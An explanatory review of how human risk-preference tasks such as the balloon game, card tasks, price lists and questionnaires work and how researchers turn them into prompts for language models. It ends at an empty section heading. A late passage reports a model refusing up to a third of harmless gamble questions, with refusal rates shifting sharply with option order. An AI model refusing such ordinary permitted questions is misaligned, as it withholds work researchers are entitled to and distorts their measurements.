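# Measuring risk preferences in language models with human behavioural tasks

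## Risk preference and the tasks that measure it in people

Risk preference, or risk attitude, is how willing an agent is to accept uncertain outcomes instead of a certain one, given what it believes about the odds. It affects how people invest, gamble, drive and look after their health, and economists and psychologists have built dozens of instruments to measure it. In some, participants play for small sums by pumping up balloons on a screen, turning over cards or choosing between lotteries. In others, they fill in questionnaires about themselves. Researchers have also given several of these instruments to language models. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), for example, used two of the games and two questionnaires in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. But the instruments were designed for people, and researchers still disagree about what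 people's scores mean.

### Expected value, utility and prospect theory

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble that pays 20 with probability one half and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. For this gamble, it is 10 for a risk-neutral agent, below 10 for a risk-averse agent and above 10 for a risk-seeking agent.

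Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility function that flattens out, so that each extra unit of money adds less than the one before. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of money. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, and the sure amount with that same utility is 2.24², which is 5. This agent would trade the gamble for anything above 5, even though the gamble pays 10 on average. The risk premium, here the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, divided by the expected value, is (5 − 10)/10, or −50%. (Many textbooks subtract the other way round, which makes the premium positive for a risk-averse agent.)

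The square root belongs to a family of functions with constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r) when r is not 1, and u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

The coefficient r is zero for a risk-neutral agent, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one. Setting r = 0.5 gives twice the square root, and the doubling doesn't affect choices. For any r below 1, the certainty equivalent of the gamble above is 20 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)), which is about 7.4 at r = 0.3 and about 14.1 at r = −1. Risk aversion is "constant relative" because if every payoff grows a hundredfold, so does the certainty equivalent, and the risk premium stays the same fraction of the expected value.

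No single value of r fits a person who buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, accounts for such cases by changing the model in three ways. First, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and the value curve flattens in both directions away from it. Second, losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Third, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

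Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on all of this. They wrote the value of a gain as x^0.88 and the value of a loss as −2.25 × (−x)^0.88. The weight of a probability p was

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These are median estimates from only 25 graduate students, though the literature has used them as defaults ever since.

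These estimates imply that the median student would give a one-half chance a weight of about 0.42 and so value a one-half chance of 20 at about 7.5, which is mildly risk-averse. A 1% chance of 1,000 has the same expected value of 10, but the student would give it a weight of about 0.055 and value it at about 37, which is strongly risk-seeking. When losses are possible, the student is cautious again, and would want a possible win of about 27 before accepting a coin flip that could lose 10. Under prospect theory, then, a person has no single level of risk aversion, and the level a task measures depends on which gambles it contains.

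### The Balloon Analogue Risk Task

*Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (Lejuez, Read and colleagues, 2002) introduced the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), a game meant to feel more like real risk-taking than a list of lotteries does. The player sees a small balloon on a screen, and each click on a pump inflates it a little and adds 5 cents to a temporary bank. The player can press a "collect" button at any time to move the money to a permanent bank and start a new balloon. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses the money in the temporary bank and moves on to the next balloon.

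The original game had 90 balloons, 30 in each of three colours. *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020), a critical review of the task, describes how the game determines when a balloon bursts. For a blue balloon, the computer draws a number from 1 to 128 at random on each pump, without replacement, and the balloon bursts when the computer draws the 1. The chance of a burst is therefore 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second if the balloon survives the first, and 1/(128 − i + 1) on pump i if it survives all earlier pumps. Yellow balloons use the numbers 1 to 32 and orange ones 1 to 8. The experimenters did not tell players any of this, including that the risk of a burst depended on the colour.

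Suppose that a player decides in advance to pump a blue balloon n times and then collect. The balloon survives all n pumps with probability

(127/128) × (126/127) × … × ((128−n)/(129−n)) = (128−n)/128,

since every other term cancels. In other words, each burst point from 1 to 128 is equally likely. The player who gets that far collects n times the reward per pump, so the expected earnings of the plan are

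n(128−n)/128 × the reward per pump.

The factors n and 128 − n always add to 128, so their product is largest when they are equal, at n = 64. A plan of 64 pumps earns an average of 64 × 64/128 = 32 rewards per balloon, or 160 cents at 5 cents a pump. A plan of 30 pumps earns an average of 30 × 98/128, or about 23 rewards (115 cents), which is 72% of the maximum.

Considering one pump at a time gives the same result. After 63 pumps the player has accumulated $3.15. The 64th pump adds 5 cents but carries a 1 in 65 chance of losing the whole sum, so on average it gains a fraction of a cent. The 65th loses about as much. Expected earnings change very little near the best plan of 64 pumps. A plan of n pumps earns, on average, 1 − ((n − 64)/64)² of the maximum, so a plan of 50 pumps earns 95% of it, and a plan of 98 earns exactly as much as a plan of 30.

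People tend to stop pumping too early in the balloon analogue risk task to earn the most on average. *Variations on the balloon analogue risk task* (Young and McCoy, 2018) reports that participants in the study by Lejuez and colleagues averaged 28 pumps on the blue balloons, 11 on the yellow and 3.5 on the orange, when the best numbers were 64, 16 and 4. Later studies that used only the 128-pump balloon found similar averages, and De Groot gives 26 to 35 as the usual range. Lejuez and colleagues interpreted the early stopping as risk aversion.

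These averages are adjusted pumps, the usual BART score, which counts only the balloons that did not burst. Burst balloons are excluded because a burst ends the player's turn before the experimenter can see how far the player meant to pump. This removes only part of the bias, since the balloons that burst tend to be the ones the player meant to pump furthest. A player who plans 20 pumps on half the balloons and 80 on the other half plans 50 on average, but 84% of the short plans survive and only 38% of the long ones, so the adjusted score is about 38. A player who plans 50 pumps every time has no such bias, so erratic players score lower than consistent players with the same average plan. Censored regression, a standard statistical remedy, treats each burst as a lower bound on the number of pumps the player intended. Young and McCoy applied it to the BART.

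### Card tasks, price lists and questionnaires

The Columbia Card Task (CCT), which Figner and colleagues published in 2009, also lets the player keep taking risks for more points, but it shows the odds. The player faces 32 face-down cards. Each gain card turned over adds points, and a loss card subtracts points and ends the round. The screen shows the number of loss cards and the size of the gain and the loss. In the "hot" version the player turns cards one at a time and sees each result, and in the "cold" version the player names a number of cards to turn. The measure of risk taking is the number of cards turned. Varying the three displayed quantities separately shows which of them a player responds to. With one loss card, a gain of 10 and a loss of 250, a risk-neutral player would stop after 6 or 7 cards; with a gain of 30, the same player would turn 23.

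A price list is a series of choices between one gamble and rising sure amounts. The square-root agent from above, offered a 50% chance of 20 against 1, 2, 3 and so on, would take the gamble until the sure amount reached 5 and the sure amount from then on. The switching point is the agent's certainty equivalent. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) uses a similar design in which the odds change from row to row. Option A pays 2.00 or 1.60 dollars and option B pays 3.85 or 0.10. The chance of the higher payoff rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person picks A four times and then switches to B, while someone with r = 0.5 picks A six times. About two-thirds of Holt and Laury's participants chose A more than four times. Participants became more cautious when the real payoffs were multiplied by twenty, which is evidence against the assumption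 that relative risk aversion is constant.

In the Iowa Gambling Task (1994), the player draws about 100 cards from four decks and has to learn from the draws which decks are better. Two decks pay 100 a card but carry penalties that leave the player 250 down after ten cards. The other two pay only 50 a card but leave the player 250 up. In the Cambridge Gambling Task (1999), a token is hidden under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses the colour of that box, then stakes a share of their points on the guess. Because the player can see how many boxes there are of each colour, they don't have to learn the odds, and the size of their stake gives some indication of their appetite for risk, separate from their skill at judging odds.

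DOSPERT, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, is a self-report questionnaire. In the 2006 version, respondents rate on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to do each of 30 activities, such as white-water rafting at high water. The items cover ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational and social risks, and each area gets its own score. Companion versions collect ratings of how risky and how rewarding the activities seem, so that researchers can examine whether people who take more risks like risk more or perceive less of it.

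| Measure | What it records | Where the odds come from |
|---|---|---|
| BART | Pumps on balloons that did not burst | The player learns them from bursts |
| Columbia Card Task | Number of cards turned | On the screen |
| Price list | The point where the player switches | Written in each choice |
| Iowa Gambling Task | Draws from good and bad decks | The player learns them from wins and losses |
| Cambridge Gambling Task | Share of points staked | Visible in the coloured boxes |
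| DOSPERT | Stated likelihood of doing something | The respondent's own beliefs |

### Belief and caution in the same score

The right-hand column matters because risk preference is, by definition, a willingness to take chances given what the agent believes about the odds. The experimenter knows roughly what the player believes when the odds are on the screen, but not in the BART. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have used "risk" for situations where the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" for those where they are not. De Groot's first criticism of the BART is that players move gradually from uncertainty towards risk as they watch balloons burst, at a pace that nobody can observe and that probably differs from player to player.

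By the formulas above, a player's beliefs about the balloon can produce the same score as risk aversion. Two players could both stop at 28 pumps for different reasons. The first has constant relative risk aversion and knows that a blue balloon holds 128 numbers, so the best plan is 128 × (1−r)/(2−r) pumps. That gives 43 for the square-root agent and 28 for a strongly risk-averse agent with r of about 0.72. The second player is risk-neutral but thinks that no balloon can survive more than 56 pumps, so the best plan is half of 56, which is also 28.

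The averages for the three colours point towards belief as at least part of the answer. If players knew the odds and had one fixed r, they would stop at the same fraction of the best plan whatever the colour, since the number of draws only scales the formula up or down. In fact they reached about 44% of the best plan on blue balloons, 69% on yellow and 88% on orange. Read as pure risk preference, those figures need an r of roughly 0.72, 0.48 and 0.22, three attitudes in one group of people, with the most caution where any given pump was safest. Young and McCoy call this pattern paradoxical. It is much less strange if players cannot tell the colours apart very well and err towards a middling balloon. De Groot adds that a range of 128 burst points is hard to learn from a few dozen balloons, and that players do come closer to 64 in the last ten balloons than before. (The bias in adjusted pumps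 muddies the comparison somewhat, so the exact values of r deserve little weight.)

People may also cash in early for more mundane reasons, such as boredom or a wish to finish and go home. Young and McCoy tested two such explanations. In an experiment with 114 students, some pressed a key for every increment while others watched the balloon inflate by itself, and the second group still cashed in early. In another experiment, players stopped too soon even though every trial lasted equally long and cashing in saved no time. Seeing the balloon pop immediately, rather than learning about it when the trial ended, made people more cautious at first, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the session.

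Changing what players know changes the scores a great deal. Pleskac and colleagues (2008), whose work De Groot reviews, had players type in the number of pumps beforehand and showed them every balloon's burst point afterwards. They also told players that the range was 1 to 128 and that 64 was the best number overall. Women then averaged 57.7 pumps and men 63.7. Two later studies dropped the advice, which might itself have led players to type 64, but kept the typed answers and full feedback. They still found averages of 61.9 and 58.5. Much of the gap between 28 and 64 in the ordinary game therefore seems to come from its format and from what players do not know, so it seems a mistake to call all of it risk aversion.

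A drawback of the improved version is that some players, often with a background in science or engineering, work out the best plan without help and repeatedly enter 64. De Groot argues that these answers reflect cognitive ability rather than willingness to take risks. Because taking more risk earns more money on average up to pump 64, a higher score can come from a bolder player or a better-informed one. To show that someone is risk-seeking, an experimenter would need to see them prefer the more variable of two options with equal expected value, and the BART never offers that choice. Researchers can use computational models to try to separate these influences afterwards. The best-known model, by Wallsten and colleagues, has one parameter for risk-taking, one for consistency of responding and two for learning, but other researchers could not reliably recover the learning parameters from the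 data that a BART session yields.

### How well the measures work in people

If several instruments measure the same trait, they should rank people in roughly the same order, and that order should hold when the same people are retested months later. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) ran the most thorough single test of this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day completing 39 measures. Twenty-two came from questionnaires, including DOSPERT. Nine came from behavioural tasks, including the BART, the Columbia Card Task and a price list, nearly all with real money at stake. The other eight were counts of actual risky activities such as smoking, drinking and gambling. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

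Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since pooled 57 samples from long-running surveys, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. Both teams reached similar conclusions. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rank people identically, and 0 would mean that the measures are unrelated.

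| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Between one questionnaire measure and another | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Between one activity count and another | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Between one behavioural task and another | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Between tasks and questionnaires | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Between tasks and activity counts | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |
| Stability of questionnaires | 0.68 | 0.61 |
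| Stability of activity counts | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stability of behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

(The stability rows are not quite like for like. Frey and colleagues correlated scores six months apart, whereas Bagaïni and colleagues estimated what share of the differences between people is free of random error.)

The figures for the tasks are very low, so an experimenter who knows how much risk a person takes in the balloon task can barely predict how many cards that person will turn. Frey and colleagues also ranked all participants on each task and averaged each person's ranks, and the spread of those averages was almost what random ranking would produce. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) separately analysed the same participants' behavioural tasks and found no more consistency when they compared fitted prospect-theory parameters instead of raw scores.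 The inconsistency therefore does not seem to be due to the scoring formula.

Noise explains only part of the weak correlation between tasks. Two unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly, but if two tasks each have a stability of 0.46, their correlation could still reach 0.46, far above the observed 0.08. Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for unreliability and the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained, although they caution that such corrections become unstable with measures as noisy as some of these. In the pooled data, reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed with each other. It mattered more whether the two measures were of the same kind and covered the same area of life.

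The BART has higher test-retest reliability than the average task. White, Lejuez and de Wit (2008), in *Test-Retest Characteristics of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, found a correlation of 0.77 between adjusted pumps on separate days. This suggests that people play the balloon game fairly consistently, at least over short periods. However, the BART's weak links with other tasks are evidence against interpreting that consistency as a risk preference.

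Evidence that these tasks predict real-life behaviour is mixed. In the original study of 86 participants, BART scores correlated with self-reported addictive, health and safety risks, and they added predictive power beyond demographics and questionnaires. This is a large part of why the task became popular. In the much larger Basel and Berlin sample, the average correlation between behavioural tasks and actual risky activities was 0.03. That average covers all the tasks, not just the BART, so it does not refute the earlier result, but a study of 86 people is weak evidence that the number of pumps reflects how much risk someone takes in daily life.

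Questionnaires and activity counts gave more consistent results than the behavioural tasks. Frey and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one general factor, which they call R, and seven narrower ones. R accounted for 61% of the variance that the model could explain, and scores on it correlated at 0.85 across the six months, about as high as anything in the study. But the whole model explained only 31% of the variance in the 39 measures, so R accounted for about a fifth of the total, and it was related weakly or not at all to the behavioural tasks. When the researchers tightened the criteria for including a measure, 13 of the 39 remained, none of them behavioural tasks.

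Researchers still don't know why people's choices in different games agree so poorly. One proposal is that people construct their preferences during the task from whatever it makes salient, rather than arriving with them, so a balloon task and a price list produce different preferences in the same person. Another is that the tasks also require other abilities, such as learning or arithmetic. In the Basel and Berlin data, numeracy predicted choices among lotteries, but only weakly. The stakes may also be too small for people to care about. Frey and colleagues doubt that small stakes are enough to explain the poor agreement, because questionnaires agree with one another even though they involve no stakes.

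Some of the agreement between questionnaires may well arise because people describe themselves in the same flattering or mistaken way each time. As evidence against this explanation, Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait. In that research, reports from people who know the respondent correlate at about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. Their own explanation for the agreement is that a person answering a general question about risk draws on many remembered episodes, while a task measures behaviour on a single occasion in an unusual situation.

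All of these coefficients describe how people rank against each other. However, a test on which everybody gave the same answer every time would be perfectly repeatable and would measure no differences between people. Frey and colleagues checked for this and found that participants' scores varied about equally on tasks and questionnaires, with a standard deviation of roughly 30% of the mean in both cases.

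## How a human task is turned into a prompt and scored

A language model reads and writes text, so to have one play the balloon game, a researcher must describe the balloon, the pump and the collect button in words. The model reads the rules and the current state of the game and gives an answer, which a program converts into a move. The researcher also decides how much to tell the model, what form its answers should take, how often to ask and which number to report. Some of these seemingly technical decisions can determine the result by themselves.

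### The balloon game in CogBench

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) rewrote seven experiments from cognitive psychology, including the BART, as text and ran them on 35 language models. Letters A, B and C replaced the three balloon colours. Each game had ten balloons of each letter, few enough for the record of play to fit into models that could only read short texts. The burst rule was the same as in the original, with a 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128 chance of bursting on the first pump, depending on the letter. The researchers shuffled which letter stood for which balloon, in case a model favoured a particular letter.

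The prompt began with the rules, which awarded one point per successful inflation and set the goal of earning as many points as possible over all 30 balloons. As in the original game, the rules left out the odds. The record of past play followed, with one line per balloon giving its letter, the number of inflations, the points and whether it exploded. The prompt ended with a question and the first word of the answer, "Option", which the model had to complete with a 1 to skip or a 0 to inflate. The program then carried out the move and prompted the model again.

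Coda-Forno and colleagues allowed one token (a word or piece of a word) per answer, so the models had no room to reason before choosing. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero, so each model always wrote the token to which it assigned the highest probability. Each model played the whole game ten times. Since its answers involved no chance, the games differed only in things like the burst points and the shuffling of letters.

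The results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 or earlier. Coda-Forno and colleagues discuss seven of the best-known ones in detail. GPT-4 and Claude-1 matched people's scores on five of the six tasks that had a performance score, but all seven models did badly on the BART. Each took an extreme approach to risk, either never pumping or always pumping. LLaMA-2-70, an open model from Meta, and its chat version, which Meta had trained further for conversation, took opposite extremes but earned the same number of points. Both approaches earn nothing, because a player who never pumps has no points to collect and one who never stops loses them all.

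The researchers also tested a guess that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would take more risks than proprietary ones. Companies often put hidden instructions in front of a user's prompt, and these might make proprietary models more cautious. In the regression, open models instead took fewer risks (β = −0.612, p < 0.001). But only six of the models were proprietary, and most of the open ones were versions or descendants of LLaMA-2. The regression accounted for family ties between models, but the sample of open models was still narrow. If most scores are at two extremes, the coefficient also mainly reflects how many models in each group never stopped and, to a much lesser degree, how much risk a typical model took.

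The extremes may reflect the models' attitudes, but temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer, could also produce them. Suppose a model gives "inflate" a probability of 0.9 at every step. If its answers are drawn at random with these probabilities, it makes nine pumps on average before it skips, ignoring bursts. At temperature zero, the same model never skips. A model that gives "inflate" a probability of 0.45 would sometimes pump under random draws but never at temperature zero. A model at temperature zero stops partway only if its probability of inflating starts above one half and falls below it as the pumps add up.

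A model can pump a balloon a few times and then stop only if the prompt changes between pumps. If the model read the same text before every pump, it could only repeat its last answer until the balloon burst. Coda-Forno and colleagues' example prompt doesn't show whether the model saw a running count, since it lists balloon 5 as burst and then asks what to do with balloon 5. The digits may also have contributed to the extreme results. "Option 1" is a much more common phrase than "Option 0", and although the researchers describe shuffling the letters, they do not mention swapping the digits. A model that tends to write a 1 after "Option" would look extremely cautious. None of this shows that the procedure caused the extremes, but it is a good reason not to call these models reckless or timid.

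### A score for a player who never stops

The usual BART score, adjusted pumps, is the average number of pumps on unexploded balloons, so it is undefined at one of these extremes, when every balloon bursts. People rarely burst every balloon, but some of the CogBench models did. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore averaged inflation attempts over all balloons, including those that burst.

The new score can be computed for every player, but it understates the number of pumps a player planned because a burst cuts the count short. If a player plans n pumps and the balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to N, the average number of attempts is n − n(n−1)/(2N), as long as n is no larger than N. The best plan for the largest balloon is 64 pumps, which gives an average of 64 − 15.75, or 48.25. The table applies the formula to CogBench's mix of balloons.

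| Plan | Adjusted pumps | Average attempts | Points per balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 pumps on every balloon | 20 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Best plan (4, 16 and 64 pumps) | 28 | 21.3 | 14 |
| Never stop | no score | 28.5 | 0 |

A player who never stops scores 28.5 because that is the average burst point of the three kinds of balloon, so the score reflects only the balloons. It is only a third higher than the score of a player who follows the best plan, even though the best plan earns 14 points a balloon and never stopping earns none. In a game of 30 balloons, luck would typically move the average for a player who never stops by about 4 in either direction. Human studies can reduce this problem by using the same sequence of burst points for everyone, as *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment* did. Reporting both the average number of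 attempts and the share of balloons that burst would also make a reckless player easy to spot.

### Asking for the number in advance

Researchers can ask the model in advance how many times it would pump the balloon. This records the intended number even if the balloon bursts, so the score needs no adjustment for bursts. It also takes only one question per balloon, whereas a model that decides pump by pump and stops after 64 pumps has to answer 65 times. Kocielnik and colleagues used this format for both the BART and the Columbia Card Task in their experiments on steering models by intervening on their internals. For the BART, they gave the reward per pump and stated that the balloon would burst at an unknown point. For the card task, they gave the number of loss cards, the gain and the loss, and asked for a number of cards from 0 to 32.

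The two formats measure slightly different things. In the pump-by-pump game, the player can react to what has happened so far, whereas a number given in advance is a plan. If the researcher asks only once, the player also cannot learn from bursts, and the answer depends on what the model assumes about the balloon. When people typed in a number and saw every burst point afterwards, they pumped about twice as far as in the pump-by-pump game, so a model's stated number should not be compared with the human average from that game.

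Kocielnik and colleagues also did not let their models write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and with an open model a researcher can read these probabilities directly. They added up the probabilities of all the numbers above half the maximum, did the same for the rest, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

score = ln( P(more than half) / P(half or fewer) ).

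If a model puts 80% of the probability on turning more than 16 cards, its score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, while an even split scores zero. This method needs one pass through the model and gives the same result every time. Sampling answers instead introduces an error that shrinks slowly as more samples are taken. When two answers are equally likely, the share of either one in 50 samples still has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

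This score is well suited to detecting a small shift in one model, which is what Kocielnik and colleagues needed, but it is a poor measure of how much risk a model takes. A model that nearly always names 2 cards and one that nearly always names 15 both choose from the lower half of the range, so their scores differ only by the small probability each gives to numbers in the upper half. The score also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide. It works poorly for models that reason at length before they answer, because the final choice depends on text the model has not yet written when the probabilities are read.

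A more serious problem is that the next token may not be an answer. Models trained to follow instructions often open with a preamble such as "I would". Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much of the probability fell on valid answers and found 98% for the card task but only about 4% for the BART. The BART scores are therefore based on a small fraction of what the models might have written. Comparisons within the BART can still be sound, as the researchers argue, because the figure stayed at about 4% however strongly they steered the model. But we can't tell from the scores how many pumps the models would have named if allowed to finish a sentence.

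These were four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of the time. Searches of preprints, medical papers and the wider web in late 2026 found no BART results for any frontier model released in 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether current frontier models would still pump all the time or never. Researchers who tested such models used other tasks. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Cambridge Gambling Task. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Rong, Huang and colleagues had six models play poker and counted how often each one entered a hand and how often it raised early.

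### A price list from 5 to 15

A price list is easier to turn into a prompt than the balloon task because it already consists of words and numbers. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. (These tokens are play money, not units of text.) The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of 1, and each model faced each of the eleven amounts 50 times. Some earlier studies showed the whole list at once, as a person would see it on a form. Mikaelson and colleagues normally put one choice in each prompt, with no hint that others would follow, so that the model could not use the range of amounts as a clue.

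The result is a share of sure choices at each amount. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to these shares,

P(sure choice at amount x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

and took the certainty equivalent to be the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −a/b. For example, a = −17 and b = 2 give a certainty equivalent of 8.5, which is a risk premium of −15%. The table shows how different answering patterns would turn out. Each column gives the percentage of sure choices at one amount.

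| Pattern | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles at 9, takes the sure 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Chooses at random at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Still gambles at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Switches gradually (a = −17, b = 2) | 5 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 99 | 8.5 |
| Always picks whichever option comes first | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | none |

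The gamble is worth 10 on average, so a risk-neutral player is indifferent when the sure amount is also 10. If the player breaks the tie by taking the sure 10, they switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. Taken literally, that is a risk premium of −5%, but Mikaelson and colleagues correctly count their value of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality.

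However, the list cannot distinguish a risk-neutral model from a slightly cautious one, because any player whose true certainty equivalent lies between 9 and 10 gives the same answers. Under constant relative risk aversion utility, that range covers every r from 0 to about 0.13. A finer list, with sure amounts of 9.2, 9.4 and so on, would narrow the range.

A score can also be lost at the ends of the list, as it can with adjusted pumps. The agent with square-root utility has a certainty equivalent of 5 for this gamble, so it would be indifferent in the first row and take the sure amount in every row from 6 upwards. The researcher would learn only that the switch comes at 5 or lower. The last row of the table shows a different failure, a model that always picks the first option. Mikaelson and colleagues put the sure amount first in half of the prompts and the gamble first in the other half,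 so this model takes the sure amount half the time whatever its size, and the flat curve shows that it has no meaningful switching point. If the sure amount had always come first, the same model would have looked extremely risk-averse.

Comparing price lists with different gambles takes another step. The risk premium as a percentage of the expected value depends on how far apart the payoffs are. Someone offered a coin flip between 8.5 and 11.5 can't reasonably show a premium beyond 15% in either direction, because no sensible player values the flip below its worst outcome or above its best. For the flip between 0 and 20, the limit is 100%. Where spreads differ, Mikaelson and colleagues therefore report the position of the certainty equivalent between the low payoff L and the high payoff H:

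u = (CE − L) / (H − L).

A u of 0.5 indicates risk neutrality, and lower values indicate caution. For the wide flip, a certainty equivalent of 9 gives a premium of −10% and a u of 0.45. For the narrow flip, a certainty equivalent of 9.7 gives a premium of only −3% but a u of 0.4, so by this measure it is the more cautious choice. The formula does not assume any particular utility function, which is useful because the researchers note that earlier studies do not support a single stable one for language models. The formula is this simple only when both outcomes are equally likely.

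Small changes in wording can push a model towards a particular method. In the version with dollars, Mikaelson and colleagues included the gamble's expected value in the prompt and asked for reasoning before the answer. A model that switches at the expected value in that version may only have compared two numbers in the prompt, so the switch doesn't by itself show that newer models calculate expected value on their own.

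### What changes in translation

The most obvious thing lost in turning a human task into a prompt is real money, since a model can't collect winnings. In *The moderating role of legal emotions*, a study of risk-taking among college students, each pump in the balloon game earned a hundredth of a yuan, which the researchers paid out after the session. But some human studies also use hypothetical money. In *Multidimensional impulsivity as a mediator of early life stress and alcohol dependence*, participants received no real money from the balloon game, and the experimenters told them to act as if it were real. Hypothetical stakes alone therefore don't separate models from people, but a comparison between a model and people who played for cash needs to account for the difference in stakes. Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as real payoffs grew.

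Mikaelson and colleagues used play tokens, which have no exchange rate and few associations, partly because models are trained on so much text about what people do with money. In some versions, the researchers told the model that more tokens would mean more computing power for it, or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, but did not try to convince it that it would receive the reward. This makes the stakes more relevant to a model, but a player who prefers a sure 9 tokens to a coin flip for 20 may still either dislike risk or have little use for the extra tokens. Economists usually represent both with one utility curve. That simplification is reasonable for people and money, but it is hard to say what use a model has for tokens.

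A burst is also less vivid in text. In the balloon game that *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) describes, the balloon swelled on the screen with each key press, and a burst came with a picture of an explosion and a bang. In CogBench the model read that the balloon "did explode", and it has no body to react. How much this matters is unclear even for people, since in Young and McCoy's experiments the extra caution from seeing the balloon pop immediately had worn off by the end of the session. A model can still respond to emotional language. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts meant to induce anxiety made models explore more in a game with two slot machines. According to the same paper, it is largely unexplored whether the known effects of emotion on human decisions carry over to models that make a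 long series of choices.

A person partly remembers the last dozen balloons, while a model sees an exact record of whatever the researcher has put in the prompt and nothing else. If a new game starts with an empty record, the model has no information about the previous one. Even an exact record does not help much if it contains little information. A player who always stops at 28 pumps will see only about two of ten large balloons burst, and a player who never pumps will see none. The record could even make a model keep repeating its first choice, because language models tend to continue clear patterns in their text, such as a column of zeros.

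The BART's main weakness is that it combines belief about the risk and caution in one score. Adding a question about belief to the prompt would help separate them. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) had models fly a simulated drone across a windy grid. At each step, the model was given its position, battery level and nearby walls, and had to return a move and an estimate of the danger from 0 to 100. If two models rated the danger equally but flew differently, that would be closer to a difference in risk preference. This assumes that the stated estimate is the belief that guided the move, which the format doesn't guarantee.

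A large model's training data probably includes descriptions of the BART, the price list and their typical results, whereas few human participants have read about the balloon task they are given. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that their benchmark, CogBench, is hard to game because a program generates many of the problems afresh. This protects against memorised answers, but new burst points do not change the best strategy, so a model that recognises the game could reproduce the best answer, 64 pumps, from its training data without calculating it. The older models in CogBench clearly did not do this. Mikaelson and colleagues worry about a different kind of contamination, in which a model asked about hypothetical money reproduces the attitudes of the people in its training data.

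Some models refuse to answer individual questions, which human participants seldom do. Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so often, up to a third of the time even for some gambles with no story attached. The refusals seemed to depend on wording. In a scenario about the model's own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, never refused the same prompts.

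How a researcher handles refusals can change the score. Suppose a model is asked 50 times to choose between a gamble and a sure amount of 9, and it refuses 20 times, gambles 18 times and takes the sure amount 12 times. If the researcher drops the refusals, the model takes the sure amount 40% of the time, which suggests a certainty equivalent above 9. If the researcher counts refusals as choices of the sure amount, the share is 64% and the certainty equivalent seems to be below 9. Neither treatment is clearly right, since refusing to play is not the same as taking the sure amount. Studies should therefore report refusals separately.

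Finally, a study of models often runs one model many times, where a study of people would test many participants. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), for instance, compares 764 people with 100 runs of Llama-3.3-70B. Those runs are more like one person tested 100 times than like 100 people. More runs give a more precise estimate for that model, and enough of them make even a trivial gap from the human average statistically significant, but they don't show how other models behave. The spread between runs is also no substitute for differences between people, because it comes from random sampling of the model's output and shrinks or vanishes as the temperature falls to zero.

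Some researchers try to create a population with persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a described person. The same paper includes 800 such runs, 200 with a risk-averse profile, 200 with a neutral one and 400 with a risky one. These runs can show whether the model follows its instructions. But the researchers wrote the variety into the prompts, so the spread of scores cannot show how much risk preferences would vary without the personas.

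## The view that models have stable risk attitudes

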